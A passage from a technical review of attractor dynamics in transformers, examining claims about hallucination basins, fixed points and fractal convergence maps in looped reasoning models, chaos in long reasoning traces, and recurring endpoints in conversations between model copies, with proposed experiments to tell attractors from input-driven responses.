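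Any return to μ must therefore come from the Jacobian condition, which the proposition assumes. A later theorem likewise assumes that each layer in a block reduces the distance to the reference state by some factor α below 1, so a state in the ball stays there and approaches the reference state. If α = 0.9, 35% of the distance is left after ten layers. The theorem correctly describes what contraction would do, but it is not evidence that a trained model contracts.

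Cherukuri and Varshney try to derive contraction from the structure of a layer. In their proof, the contraction factor is L(1 + A + F), where L, A and F are the most that normalisation, attention and the MLP can each stretch a difference between two states. They assume that L is below 1 and say that a suitable choice of radius and attention threshold then makes the factor less than 1. This does not follow, because L = 0.9 and A = F = 0.2 give a factor of 1.26. In the proof, they also normalise the residual stream after adding each layer's output, whereas the Llama and Qwen models they tested normalise the inputs to attention and the MLP and leave the stream itself unchanged.

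### Separation without trapping

The theory uses the average state for uninformative prompts as the centre. In most of their experiments, Cherukuri and Varshney instead measure each state's distances to the average of the hallucinated examples and the average of the factual ones. They use AUROC to measure how well these distances separate the two groups (0.5 is guessing).

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the AUROC was 1.000 in three small models. The best layer was layer 1 in one model and layer 3 in the other two. Trapping over many layers can't explain perfect separation so early. The prompt template for this dataset includes the answer, so a difference in wording between true and false answers is a more likely cause.

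The theory also predicts that the basins depend on the task. Questions with one right answer should have a clear hallucination basin, and common misconceptions should have several overlapping ones. In three of the four smaller models, the AUROC was about 0.98 on HaluEval QA, which has single answers, and 0.74 to 0.77 on TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B the order was reversed, with 0.57 and 0.70 on HaluEval QA and about 0.94 on TruthfulQA. These two tests used at most 1,000 examples each, but the reversal is evidence that the pattern does not depend on the task alone.

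Another theorem puts a lower limit on the spread of factual states relative to hallucinated ones, and this limit rises with the number of valid answers. But the measured ratios were higher for questions with one answer (1.82 to 10.00) than for summaries (1.01 to 1.45), which can take many valid forms. These results are consistent with the theorem only if its constant, which depends on the spread of the hallucinated states, changes between tasks to compensate.

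For evidence of causation, Cherukuri and Varshney moved factual states in a straight line towards the average hallucinated state and used a classifier trained to separate the two groups to estimate the probability of hallucination. The classifier's score almost has to rise along this line. If the average factual state scores −2 and the average hallucinated state scores +2 on the classifier's internal scale, the reported probability rises from 12% to 88% even if the language model never runs.

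They also added the direction to the model's activations while it generated text, so that the change could affect later layers. This experiment used five prompts, and the same classifier judged the hidden states. Random directions had less effect, as expected when the classifier's output depends mainly on the direction being tested. Checking whether the generated answers were true would show whether the steering made the model hallucinate more often.

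## Looped transformers with measurable fixed points

The accounts of concept attractors and hallucination basins assumed that a model's layers contract. Researchers can measure whether they do in a looped transformer, which updates its latent state s by the same rule at every loop, s′ = R(e, s), where e is the embedded prompt. They can hold e constant, choose the starting s, and run the loop until s stops changing. The residual, R(e, s) − s, is zero at a fixed point, and the eigenvalues of R's Jacobian there show whether nearby states return to it.

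### Convergence, orbits and drift

Geiping and colleagues ran their recurrent-depth model, Huginn, for 128 loops and measured how far each state was from the final state. On many tokens the state converged, though in an unsafe question it converged especially slowly around the word "wrong". On other tokens, such as the "3" in a maths problem, the state circled in an orbit. On a few it drifted in one direction, which the model might use to count loops. The training objective rewarded good predictions after a random number of loops and had no term for convergence.

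An orbit can also be an attractor if nearby states converge to it. When Geiping and colleagues restarted the loop from several random states, the same orbits, fixed points and drifts appeared each time. This is path independence as defined in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022), which requires the same long-run behaviour from every starting state, but not necessarily a fixed point. A steady drift is harder to classify because 128 loops may be too few to tell whether it ever stops.

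In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified every token in a test set of school maths problems and found that orbits and drifts were rare. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens failed to reach a fixed point. This rose to 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. In a Llama model converted into a looped model, the figure rounded to zero. Blayney and colleagues set the classification thresholds by eye, but orbits stayed rare under other settings.

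Even at a fixed point, the state can still change between layers inside the loop. Suppose the block has two layers, B₁ and B₂, and a state X returns to itself after passing through both. The state between them, Y = B₁(X), may differ from X, but it also returns to itself after passing through B₂ and then B₁. The activations therefore follow the same closed path on every loop. Blayney and colleagues observed such paths in Huginn, the converted Llama and Parcae.

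A fourth model, Ouro 1.4B, kept drifting. Ouro receives the prompt only as its starting state, whereas the other three receive it again at every loop. In untrained networks, Blayney and colleagues found that every design was unstable without this repeated input, and most were stable with it. In some of the unstable designs, the state grew without limit, which made them look convergent by cosine similarity.

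They also trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, sets how much of the old state each loop carries over. With ρ = 0.25, the model behaved consistently far beyond the 16 loops used in training. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond that range. Similarly, the driven rule x′ = ρx + u has a resting state at u/(1 − ρ) when ρ is below 1, but at ρ = 1 it adds u at every step and has no resting state.

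### Loops trained to settle

Some newer models use convergence as part of their design. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle solver with 7 million parameters that stops looping once its residual is small enough. Between loops, it multiplies the state by a factor α and adds a multiple of the input. If the layers stretch the difference between two states by at most a factor of λ, the loop is a contraction whenever αλ is below 1, and each puzzle then has exactly one fixed point. For example, with α = 0.25 and λ = 3, each loop removes at least a quarter of the difference.

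Training doesn't enforce this condition, and on some inputs the state oscillated without settling. Movahedi and colleagues therefore added damping, which moves the state only part of the way to its next value. For example, the rule x′ = −1.5x has a fixed point at 0, but a state that starts at 1 overshoots to −1.5 and then to 2.25. Moving halfway each time changes the rule to x′ = −0.25x, and the state converges to 0. Damping leaves every fixed point where it was but can turn a repelling one into an attractor. An attractor of the damped model therefore might not be an attractor of the trained block alone.

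Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, propose that a model reasons well when the correct solutions are attractors that most starting states can reach. They tested this on hard Sudokus, using 512 random starts, and found four patterns. On some puzzles no start led to the correct answer, on some only a few did, on some nearly all did, and on others correct and wrong endpoints coexisted.

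A contraction has only one fixed point, so it cannot produce different endpoints for the same puzzle. Every run was given the same puzzle, so the input cannot explain why one reached the right answer and another a wrong one. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports the same behavior in an earlier puzzle solver, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The model has several fixed points, some of them false solutions, and it usually settles on the one closest to its starting state.

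Huang and colleagues then trained the model to avoid false endpoints. They used random starting states, which penalise the model for giving different answers from different starts, and added noise at each loop, which helps it leave poor states. On mazes, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 68.6% with random starts, and to 82.2% with noise as well. Using 64 loops and 128 restarts, and selecting the run with the smallest residual, raised accuracy to 93.0% on mazes and 99.8% on Sudoku. In a model without this training, the same selection rule could do worse than a majority vote, because the model can settle just as fully on a wrong answer as on a right one.

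### Maps of convergence time

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, examined how the starting state affects the time a loop takes to settle. They held the puzzle constant and varied the start over a flat slice through the space of latent states:

z = z₀ + au + bv

Here z₀ is a random state, u and v are two random directions at right angles, and a and b run over a grid. For the Sudoku model, the state has 97 × 512 = 49,664 numbers, and a 200 by 200 grid gives 40,000 starting states. They decoded an answer after every loop, counted the loops until the answer stopped changing, and coloured each grid point by that count.

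They made such maps for an Equilibrium Reasoner on Sudoku, a Fixed-Point Reasoner on mazes, Parcae on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, and the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. On harder problems, the maps broke up into intricate patterns in which neighbouring starting points took very different lengths of time.

Basin entropy measures this intricacy. Lai and colleagues divided each map into small boxes and computed −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ for each box, where pᵢ is the share of its starts that took i loops to settle. If all the starts in a box take 8 loops, the entropy is 0. If half take 8 and half take 20, it is 0.69. In all four pairings of model and task, the average entropy over all boxes rose strongly with the average number of loops, which they used to measure difficulty. Part of this relation probably follows from the definition of entropy, because a map in which every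 start settles within two or three loops has few distinct loop counts, which keeps its entropy low.

A second measure, the uncertainty exponent α, describes how the share of pairs of starting points with different settling times varies with the distance ε between them, in proportion to ε^α. For a smooth boundary, α is 1, so halving the distance halves the share of pairs that differ. If α is 0.1, halving the distance reduces that share by only 7%, and the boundary is a fractal with dimension 2 − α = 1.9. When Lai and colleagues magnified individual maps, some kept the same complexity at every scale they examined. Others were "slim fractals", whose boundaries become simpler at higher magnification. Lai and colleagues compare slim fractals to a double pendulum with friction, which moves chaotically for a while and then comes to rest.

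The word "basin" is misleading for these maps, because the colours show how long each start takes to reach a solution. Lai and colleagues excluded slices in which fewer than 90% of starts reached the model's final solution, so in the maps behind their statistics, nearly all starts reach the same solution whatever their colour. These starts appear to belong to one basin of attraction in the strict sense.

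A point moving around a circle shows how a system with one attractor can have such sharp differences in timing. Suppose each step changes its angle θ to θ′ = θ + 28.6° × sin θ. This rule has fixed points at 0° and 180°. Each step halves a small displacement from 180°, which makes that point an attractor, and multiplies a small displacement from 0° by 1.5.

| Starting angle | Steps to come within 1° of the attractor | Direction of travel |
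|---|---|---|
| 90° | 8 | Anticlockwise |
| 1° | 19 | Anticlockwise |
| 0.1° | 25 | Anticlockwise |
| −1° | 19 | Clockwise |

Trajectories that start at 1° and −1° are 157° apart after 11 steps, then meet at 180°. Adding a second variable that halves at every step would make the point at 0° a saddle point. In a system with many saddle points, a trajectory can pass one after another, and small differences at the start then determine its route. Physicists call this transient chaos when the trajectories eventually settle.

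### Near-correct answers as saddle points

Lai and colleagues attribute the fractal maps to saddle points, which they report correspond to almost-correct answers. When they projected the latent states onto a few principal components, fast runs went directly to the solution, while slow ones wandered and lingered in places along the way. Decoding a Sudoku state from one of these places gave a grid with repeated digits. In mazes, such places corresponded to dead ends.

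To locate the boundaries between routes, they compared each run with runs from neighbouring starts and recorded the largest difference between their decoded answers before the runs met again. This difference, a version of the fast Lyapunov indicator, was larger on puzzles where the model changed its answer more often. That correlation is weak evidence for saddle points, since both quantities come from decoded answers, and a run that often changes its answer has more chances to disagree with its neighbours. The latent trajectories are better evidence. In one example, two runs that started close together reached the same solution by a direct and an indirect route, which is impossible in a contraction.

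Slow movement alone doesn't establish a saddle point, because a state can also move slowly where there is no fixed point. For example, the rule x′ = tanh(2x + 0.6) has only one fixed point, near 1, yet a state that starts at −1 takes five steps to get from −0.82 to −0.64. It slows there because the rule would also have a stable fixed point nearby if the constant 0.6 were slightly smaller. To test for saddle points in the large puzzle solvers, researchers could search near each slow passage for a state with zero residual, then check whether the Jacobian there has eigenvalues with magnitudes both above and below 1.

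### Wrong answers that lose their stability

Lai and colleagues examined stability more directly in a small looped transformer they trained from scratch to solve eight linear equations in eight unknowns. The equations use only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 3. For example, x + y = 0 and x + 2y = 1 have the solution x = 2, y = 1, because 2 + 1 = 3 leaves remainder 0 and 2 + 2 = 4 leaves remainder 1. With eight unknowns, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 candidate answers.

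Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points for a single problem, and most of them decoded to wrong answers. The state moved smoothly to a nearby fixed point, so the initial state determined the answer. These fixed points had basins of attraction in the strict sense, and convergence times showed no fractal pattern.

This changed abruptly at about 150,000 training steps. Trajectories no longer stayed at wrong answers and began to converge on the correct solution by indirect routes. At the same point, basin entropy rose, and more of the Jacobian eigenvalues along the trajectories indicated unstable directions. Lai and colleagues conclude that the wrong fixed points had lost stability and become saddle points.

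Finite-time Lyapunov exponents support this account. If a small difference changes from d₀ to dₙ over n loops, the exponent is ln(dₙ/d₀)/n. In the circle example, it is about +0.41 per step near 0° and −0.69 near 180°, so the same run has a positive exponent at first and a negative one later. Before the change in training, all the exponents in the small transformer were negative. Afterwards, some were positive for unknowns that required several steps of elimination, but those for unknowns the model could find by direct substitution were still negative.

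This experiment is the clearest evidence that wrong answers can be attractors in a transformer, because the same problem had several stable fixed points. The explanation of what happened to the wrong ones is slightly less certain. A stable fixed point can become a saddle point, but it can also collide with an unstable fixed point and vanish, leaving a slow region. Unstable directions along a trajectory are consistent with either. Tracking one wrong fixed point across checkpoints, along with its residual and eigenvalues, would show which occurred.

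The small transformer had the most stable states when it could not solve the equations, and learning to solve them removed nearly all of those states. The training methods of Huang and colleagues also push the model towards a single stable state for each puzzle.

### How the prompt selects the destination

A loop with one fixed point per prompt has an attractor given that prompt. The attractor is not a memory of the prompt, because the prompt enters again at every loop and selects the attractor each time, as u does in the driven rule. In an extreme case, one of Geiping and colleagues' failed training runs, the model learned to ignore its incoming state. Its rule was in effect s′ = R(e), and one loop gave predictions as good as 32 loops did. Such a loop is a feedforward network, even though it converges in one step from any starting state and recovers from any disturbance.

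*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) tested whether a network's answer depends on its input or its internal state. It ran small recurrent networks on a maze for 50 loops, then replaced their internal state with one from a different, already solved maze. Networks that received the original maze again at every loop solved it almost perfectly after the swap, while networks that had received it only once could not recover. If the solved state had been an attractor independent of the input, the first group should have stayed with the wrong maze's solution.

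Language models show a similar contrast. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, added noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. In the three models that receive the prompt at every loop, noise 50 times as large as the state barely changed the proportions of broken answers, fluent answers and refusals. In the five that receive it only once, noise four times as large as the state produced broken or unrelated text. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the first three models normally start from random numbers, so the noise erased no information about the prompt in them. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) argues that repeated input reduces the need for the state to carry the prompt.

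The noise also showed some limits to path independence. Word overlap between the noisy and clean answers was between 0.39 and 0.78. The models always chose the most likely token, so the answers would have been identical if the activations had fully converged to one state per token. Sixteen loops or fewer were apparently not enough to remove every difference, and a single changed token can alter everything after it.

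Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) test the prompt's role most directly in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*. They took puzzles on which Tiny Recursive Models had settled on wrong answers. With the original puzzle as input, the next loop moved the state by less than a millionth of its length. They then added a tentative entry to the puzzle, such as a digit in an empty Sudoku cell, and ran one loop from the same state. This small change was enough to unsettle the state, which moved by a median of 2.8%, 6.7% or 16.5% of its length, depending on the model.

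Shi and colleagues also proved that changing the input can remove a wrong attractor in small models of 4 × 4 Sudoku. As the input embedding changes gradually, the wrong fixed point meets an unstable one and both disappear. The same happens in the map x′ = tanh(2x + b). At b = 0, the lower stable fixed point is at −0.96 and the unstable one is at 0. At b = 0.5, they are at −0.80 and −0.59, and at about b = 0.53 they merge and vanish.

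But the same input can lead to different resting states. Shi and colleagues ran the loop from a fresh start with the tentative entry in place, then restored the original puzzle and continued for 2,048 loops. In 38 of 48 cases across three models, the state was almost stationary at the correct answer under both inputs. Without the tentative entry, the same models had settled on wrong answers to the same puzzles. The final input was identical in both cases, so the difference came from the state's history. This effect, called hysteresis, cannot occur in a system with only one resting state per input.

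Briefly changing the input moved some maze runs out of the wrong state. After one loop with the tentative entry and 511 with the original maze, 6 of 16 runs reached the correct answer. None of 128 random pushes of the same size had this effect. No Sudoku runs switched this way, so their wrong states were harder to leave. The switched mazes resemble the trials in which a brief disturbance sent the mouse premotor cortex to its other endpoint, with the advantage that the researchers knew the input exactly.

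When a model can settle into either a right or a wrong state on the same maze, the maze comes close to the constant, untuned input that Khona and Fiete allow, because the state's history determines which one the model reaches. The model remembers which of the two it reached, while the maze itself stays in the input. To test whether a model can remember a solution after the puzzle is removed, researchers could let it solve a Sudoku and then replace the injected puzzle with an empty grid, which favours no particular solution.

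### One loop and one forward pass

Ordinary transformers cannot have fixed points of this kind, because they do not apply the same layers repeatedly. Blayney and colleagues compared how attention spreads information between tokens at each layer, and found that one loop of Ouro resembles the whole depth of an ordinary Llama model. In the converted models, the loop repeats the middle stages of the original. A single pass through an ordinary transformer may therefore correspond to roughly one loop, while looped models take many loops to converge. Activations also change from layer to layer within a loop that has reached its fixed point, so recovery across the layers of one pass is a different phenomenon from convergence across loops.

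Repeated input can play a similar role in transformers without loops, since attention can resupply the text to the last position after its activation is displaced, much as input injection does in a looped model. The maze networks that recovered after their state was swapped show how complete such a recovery can be without any memory in the state itself.

Saddle points also matter for ordinary transformers, mainly because they can make activations diverge even when they would later converge. Suppose a network had only 11 layers, each applying the circle rule once. Two activations that started 2° apart would be 157° apart after the last layer, and an observer could easily conclude that they were in different basins. Eight more layers would have brought both to within 1° of the same point.

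## Long reasoning traces and models talking to themselves

An ordinary transformer also runs in a loop when it writes, because it reads its own text at every step. Two almost identical runs can drift apart, which looks like chaos, and long conversations that begin differently can end in the same place, which looks like an attractor. The text the model reads back may cause both effects.

### Two runs until their first different token

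Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small 28-layer model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They added random vectors of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the prompt's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer) and compared the resulting runs. The model always chose the most likely token.

At each generated token, they measured the distance d between the runs' last-layer states as 1 minus the cosine similarity, using a sliding window of 16 tokens. They then fitted

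d(t) = d₀e^(λt)

where t counts tokens and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. In a chaotic system, λ is positive from the start. With λ = 0.1, for example, a distance of 0.001 would grow to 0.01 after 23 tokens and to 0.1 after 46.

About 90% of the pairs behaved differently. At first, both runs produced the same tokens, and the distance between the runs could shrink, which made the exponent negative. Then their tokens diverged, and the distance jumped and soon reached its ceiling. Because an exponential curve fitted this pattern poorly, Jaca and colleagues also counted the tokens before the first difference. They interpret the jumps as what chaos looks like in a system with discrete outputs.

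A system that does not amplify differences can produce the same jump. Suppose two copies of the driven rule x′ = 0.5x + u start 0.04 apart, both with u = +0.5. After five steps they are 0.00125 apart. If one copy then receives u = −0.5, the distance grows to about 1 in a single step. The exponent measured across that step is +6.7, although the rule halves every difference and its true exponent is −0.69. The copies separate once their inputs differ, just as model runs separate once their texts differ, as with true and false answers to one prompt.

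The model chose the different token itself, so the small disturbance must have affected the choice, but it need not have grown first. Suppose the disturbance always shifts the gap between the two best tokens' scores by 0.01. The runs then differ at the first token where the gap is small enough for this shift to reverse the order. If that happens at one token in 500, the runs will match for about 500 tokens on average. The time to the first difference therefore depends partly on how often the two best scores are nearly tied.

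Having both runs read the same tokens throughout would separate the two effects. If the distance still grew exponentially, the activations themselves would be chaotic, as they can temporarily be in looped puzzle solvers. The negative exponents before the first difference suggest that the distance would not grow exponentially, at least in the newest token's state.

### The prompt as a lasting disturbance

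The disturbed prompt stays in the context, so it is more like a small permanent difference in input than a brief push. In the driven rule, a constant difference of 0.01 in u keeps two copies 0.02 apart indefinitely.

Jaca and colleagues tested the role of attention by letting each token attend only to the last w tokens, including itself. With w = 1, no disturbance could spread and the runs never diverged. With other very small windows, the runs diverged almost at once, and with large windows they diverged after a delay. At intermediate sizes, they never diverged. The researchers explain that the window eventually contained only generated tokens, which were the same in both runs.

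The number of layers limits how long this takes. Each layer can carry information forward by at most w − 1 positions, so 28 layers can carry it at most 28(w − 1). With w = 16, the disturbance cannot reach a token more than 420 positions after the prompt. If the runs have produced the same text up to then, their activations are identical from that point on. This requires no attraction, because the layers cannot carry the disturbance any further.

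The researchers also measured how much each part of a layer can amplify a disturbance. The largest stretching factor was above 1 for both attention and the MLP at every layer. Normalisation counteracts this by removing the part of a disturbance that lies along the activation vector and, when the vector is large, shrinking the rest. The residual connection then carries the original disturbance forward unchanged.

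A factor above 1 in the MLP therefore doesn't mean that the whole layer amplifies a disturbance. If normalisation divides a disturbance by 10 and the MLP multiplies it by 5, the MLP adds a vector half as long as the original disturbance. The total can be 0.5 to 1.5 times as long as the original, depending on the direction of the added vector.

Jaca and colleagues therefore also followed small disturbances through complete layers. The disturbances grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to their starting size, so there was no sign of a threshold below which the layers remove a disturbance. The smallest disturbances could not be distinguished from the rounding errors of the model's 16-bit arithmetic.

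### Debates between copies of one model

When two copies of a model talk to each other, no outside text arrives after the opening, so a recurring endpoint can't come from a user who keeps steering the conversation. But the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context) stays the same, and the opening and all earlier replies remain in the context.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of a model debate 20 controversial topics. One copy supported a proposal and the other opposed it for 20 turns. A separate model converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style. Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average from these numbers and compared the final replies. Because the numbers were computed from the replies, the endpoints describe text rather than the debating models' activations.

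They call a model's set of endpoints an "attractor-like basin" and score its separation by

S = (mean squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints) / W

where W is the mean squared distance of the model's own endpoints from their average. They treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation, and every model passes.

But no model could fail. If the other model's endpoints have spread V, and the two averages are a distance D apart, the formula works out as

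S = 1 + (V + D²)/W

which exceeds 1 for any two sets with some spread. Two identical sets would score 2. Even Gemini Flash's score of 4.08 consists of the automatic 1, another 1.99 from the other model's spread, and only 1.09 from the distance between the averages.

| Model | Separation score | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
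| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 |

A low score doesn't prove that two models overlap either, because groups with a large total spread can still be distinct in 384 dimensions. A silhouette score is more informative because it compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a two-dimensional projection, it was 0.07 when Ko and Geiping grouped endpoints by model and −0.03 by topic. Random relabelling rarely produced values this far from chance (p < 0.001), so endpoints depend on the model, but the grouping is weak.

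The last column of the table is more direct evidence about attraction. If a model's debates approached one region regardless of topic, they should become more alike. The debates became more alike in three models and spread out in the other five. The system prompts may have contributed to the spread, because each stated a view on the topic and stayed in place throughout the debate.

When Ko and Geiping gave both copies a neutral role instead of debating roles, conversations still separated by model. Repeated runs of selected debates also ended in similar regions. A model's characteristic style could explain these results without attraction. A style fully present in the first reply would not explain why the conversations moved apart gradually, but the separation could also grow because the shared opening makes up less of the context as the model adds its own text.

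Pairing different models in conversation moved their endpoints 23.6% closer together on average. Claude Haiku moved least, covering 27% of the distance to its partner's usual endpoint, while GPT-4.1 nano covered 67%. Throughout the conversation, the partner's replies keep steering the model toward particular states. Replacing the partner halfway through with a second copy of the model would show whether the model returns to its own usual endpoint.

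### Bliss, emoji and repeated goodbyes

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, describes a more striking endpoint. Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon discussed consciousness. Most then moved on to profuse gratitude, cosmic unity, emoji and empty messages, a pattern Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

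The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role. This is better evidence for attraction because those conversations began very differently. But when the two copies of the model could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually without reaching that state. Reaching it therefore depended on a rule that kept the conversation going.

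The bliss state also depended on training. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 reached this state, but none did between models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 most often shrank to single emoji (57%). Of the conversations between copies of Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

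The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes similar loops in other models. Two copies of GPT-5.2 that began by discussing climbing ended up repeating the same two short lines. When a system prompt banned frameworks and protocols, the copies still built a decision procedure by turn 22 of an open-ended conversation. With the same ban in a conversation about climbing, they stayed on topic. In OLMo, an openly documented model, every run at one training checkpoint fell into word-for-word repetition, while later versions produced more varied conversations.

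Word-for-word loops may sustain themselves through copying, since each repetition adds another example to the context and so strengthens the input that favors repeating it. Removing all but the latest message from the context would test this.

### Cycles without a history

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. In each round the model received only the latest text and the instruction, so the state did not grow and the model could not copy from earlier rounds.

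The paraphrases tended to alternate between two similar wordings. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier and subtracting the average edit distance (the share of the text that has to change) from 1, so an exact two-step cycle scores 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86, so most cycles were approximate. A text that never changed would also score 1, but comparisons between all pairs of rounds showed the alternation.

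The cycle was fairly robust. It persisted when the instruction switched randomly between four versions, and more random sampling weakened it without removing it. When the researchers altered 5% of the text after every round, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 for synonyms, 0.66 for insertions and deletions, and 0.62 for swapped words. If they compared the altered texts, the alterations alone could have lowered the score by about 0.1. Altering the text once and leaving the later rounds undisturbed would test recovery more cleanly.

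The instruction probably sets the length of the cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so a model that is likely to produce only a few wordings will alternate between the two most likely. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the version before its source and required the new text to differ from both, the cycle had three steps. The instruction is the same for every sentence, so it counts as the kind of constant, untuned input that Khona and Fiete allow.

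The wording of each starting sentence settles into its own cycle, while the meaning stays roughly the same. In that respect the loop resembles a line attractor, with the meaning as the position along the line.

### Attractors in text and attractors in activations

Wang and colleagues also alternated between four models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) during the paraphrasing, and the two-step cycle remained. The models have different weights, and only text passed between them. No pattern of activations could have survived from one round to the next, so this is an attractor in text.

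Feeding outputs back in can create such an attractor even when the activations have none of their own. Suppose a model follows the rule x′ = 0.5x + u, where u is the input, and writes "plus" when x is above zero and "minus" otherwise. If writing "plus" sets the next u to +0.5 and writing "minus" sets it to −0.5, the complete loop has two stable states, at 1 and −1. A push from 1 to −0.2 changes the word to "minus", and the state then settles at −1. But if an experimenter keeps the word at "plus", the state returns to 1 from any starting point, because the loop's memory is stored in the written word.

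Choosing a token can remove a disturbance even if every layer amplifies it. Suppose a model computes the value 3 and writes the nearest whole number. A disturbance of 0.01 that doubles in each of five layers reaches 0.32, which is too small to change the 3 to a 4. If only the text enters the next round, none of the disturbance remains. In a normal conversation, however, attention could still carry the disturbance to later tokens.

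Researchers could connect the two kinds of attractor by displacing the activations during one reply of a self-play conversation and then continuing the conversation in two ways. In the first, the model would read the exact tokens of the undisturbed conversation, and the researchers would track the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs at every layer and position. In the second, the model would write its own tokens. If the activations recovered with the tokens held fixed, that would be evidence that they contract for that text. If they did not recover, but the text still returned to its usual endpoint when the model wrote its own tokens, the feedback through text would be responsible.

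Researchers could also add the same neutral sentence to conversations with different openings, once at turn 5 and once at turn 30, and compare the activations it produces across conversations. If the conversations approach a common internal state, these activations should be closer together at turn 30 than at turn 5. Repeating the measurement with only the last reply kept in the context would show how much of that closeness comes from the latest text.

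## Experiments that separate an attractor from a response to input

Researchers who have a transformer's weights can read and overwrite every number in the model and repeat the same computation as often as they like, which neuroscientists can't do with a mouse. This access allows seven tests that could distinguish attractors from three other causes of clusters, recovery and persistence.

Each explanation can be illustrated by a simple rule. The bistable rule x′ = tanh(2x) is an example of attractor dynamics, and x′ = 0.5x + u is an example of a driven contraction. A saturating feedforward map, such as y = tanh(5u), sends its inputs to two nearly constant outputs but does not use its earlier output. Stored context follows the rule m′ = m, so a value stays the same until it is overwritten.

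### The map, the time axis and the full state

An experimenter should first write down the update rule, what counts as one step, and every variable that affects the next step. Anything missing from that list is an input. An experimenter who writes the list after seeing the results can classify a variable as state or input, whichever supports the claim.

In ordinary generation, the natural choice of state is the key-value cache. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows that the cache and the incoming token determine the next cache and prediction. The cache grows with every token unless a sliding window, like the one in Jaca and colleagues' formal description, keeps its size fixed by dropping the oldest position whenever a new one arrives. In a looped transformer, the state is the latent vectors at all positions, and the input is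 the embedded prompt.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied another kind of loop that suits these tests well. The model, which was Qwen2.5-0.5B in most of the detailed work, receives a fixed prompt followed by a single vector. The loop averages the embeddings of all 151,936 tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, and replaces the vector with this average. The prompt never changes and the context never grows, so the state is one list of 896 numbers and the rule is the same at every step. The loop contains the whole pretrained network, but it differs from ordinary text generation because it never chooses a token.

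Experimenters should also test their setup by replacing an activation with a copy of itself, which should change nothing. The disturbed and undisturbed runs should share a batch layout (the set of requests that the hardware processes together), because the layout affects rounding. When Jones changed only the layout, in 64-bit arithmetic, the text diverged in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 periodic ones. Repeated runs were identical to the last bit when the sizes of all the matrices were held fixed.

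The table gives the predictions for the other six tests. "Attractors" means two or more attractors under the same input, because a driven contraction also has one attractor for each constant input.

| Test | Attractors | Driven contraction | Saturating feedforward map | Stored context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change activations, force the same tokens | Small changes fade, large ones can switch the state for good | Every change fades | No lasting effect | The change lasts until someone rewrites the cache |
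| Change a token, restore the proposed state | The run follows the restored state | The run follows the new token | The run follows the new token | The run follows whatever is in the cache |
| Remove the context that favours one state | The state stays | The state moves to the new input's resting state | The output changes at once | The state stays until someone rebuilds the later cache entries |
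| Graded pushes | Return, or arrival at a second state | Return from every push | No state to return | Every push keeps its full size |
| Many starts, same input | A few tight endpoints | One endpoint | One output | As many endpoints as starts |
| Slow sweep of an input, up and down | Switches at different values | Retraces its path | Retraces its path | A gap that goes when someone deletes the old inputs |
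| Jacobian with respect to the earlier state | Contracts at each attractor, expands somewhere between them | Contracts everywhere | Zero | Exactly 1 |

### Forcing the same tokens

Activations and text normally change together during generation. In Akarlar's patching experiments, for example, the model generated text freely after each patch, so the effect could have persisted through either the activations or the new words.

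The forced-token design separates an attractor from a response to input. The experimenter changes an activation at one position, then feeds the same tokens to the disturbed and undisturbed runs from there on, regardless of what each would have generated. The experimenter measures the distance between the two runs' activations at every later position and layer, and the difference in their next-token probabilities.

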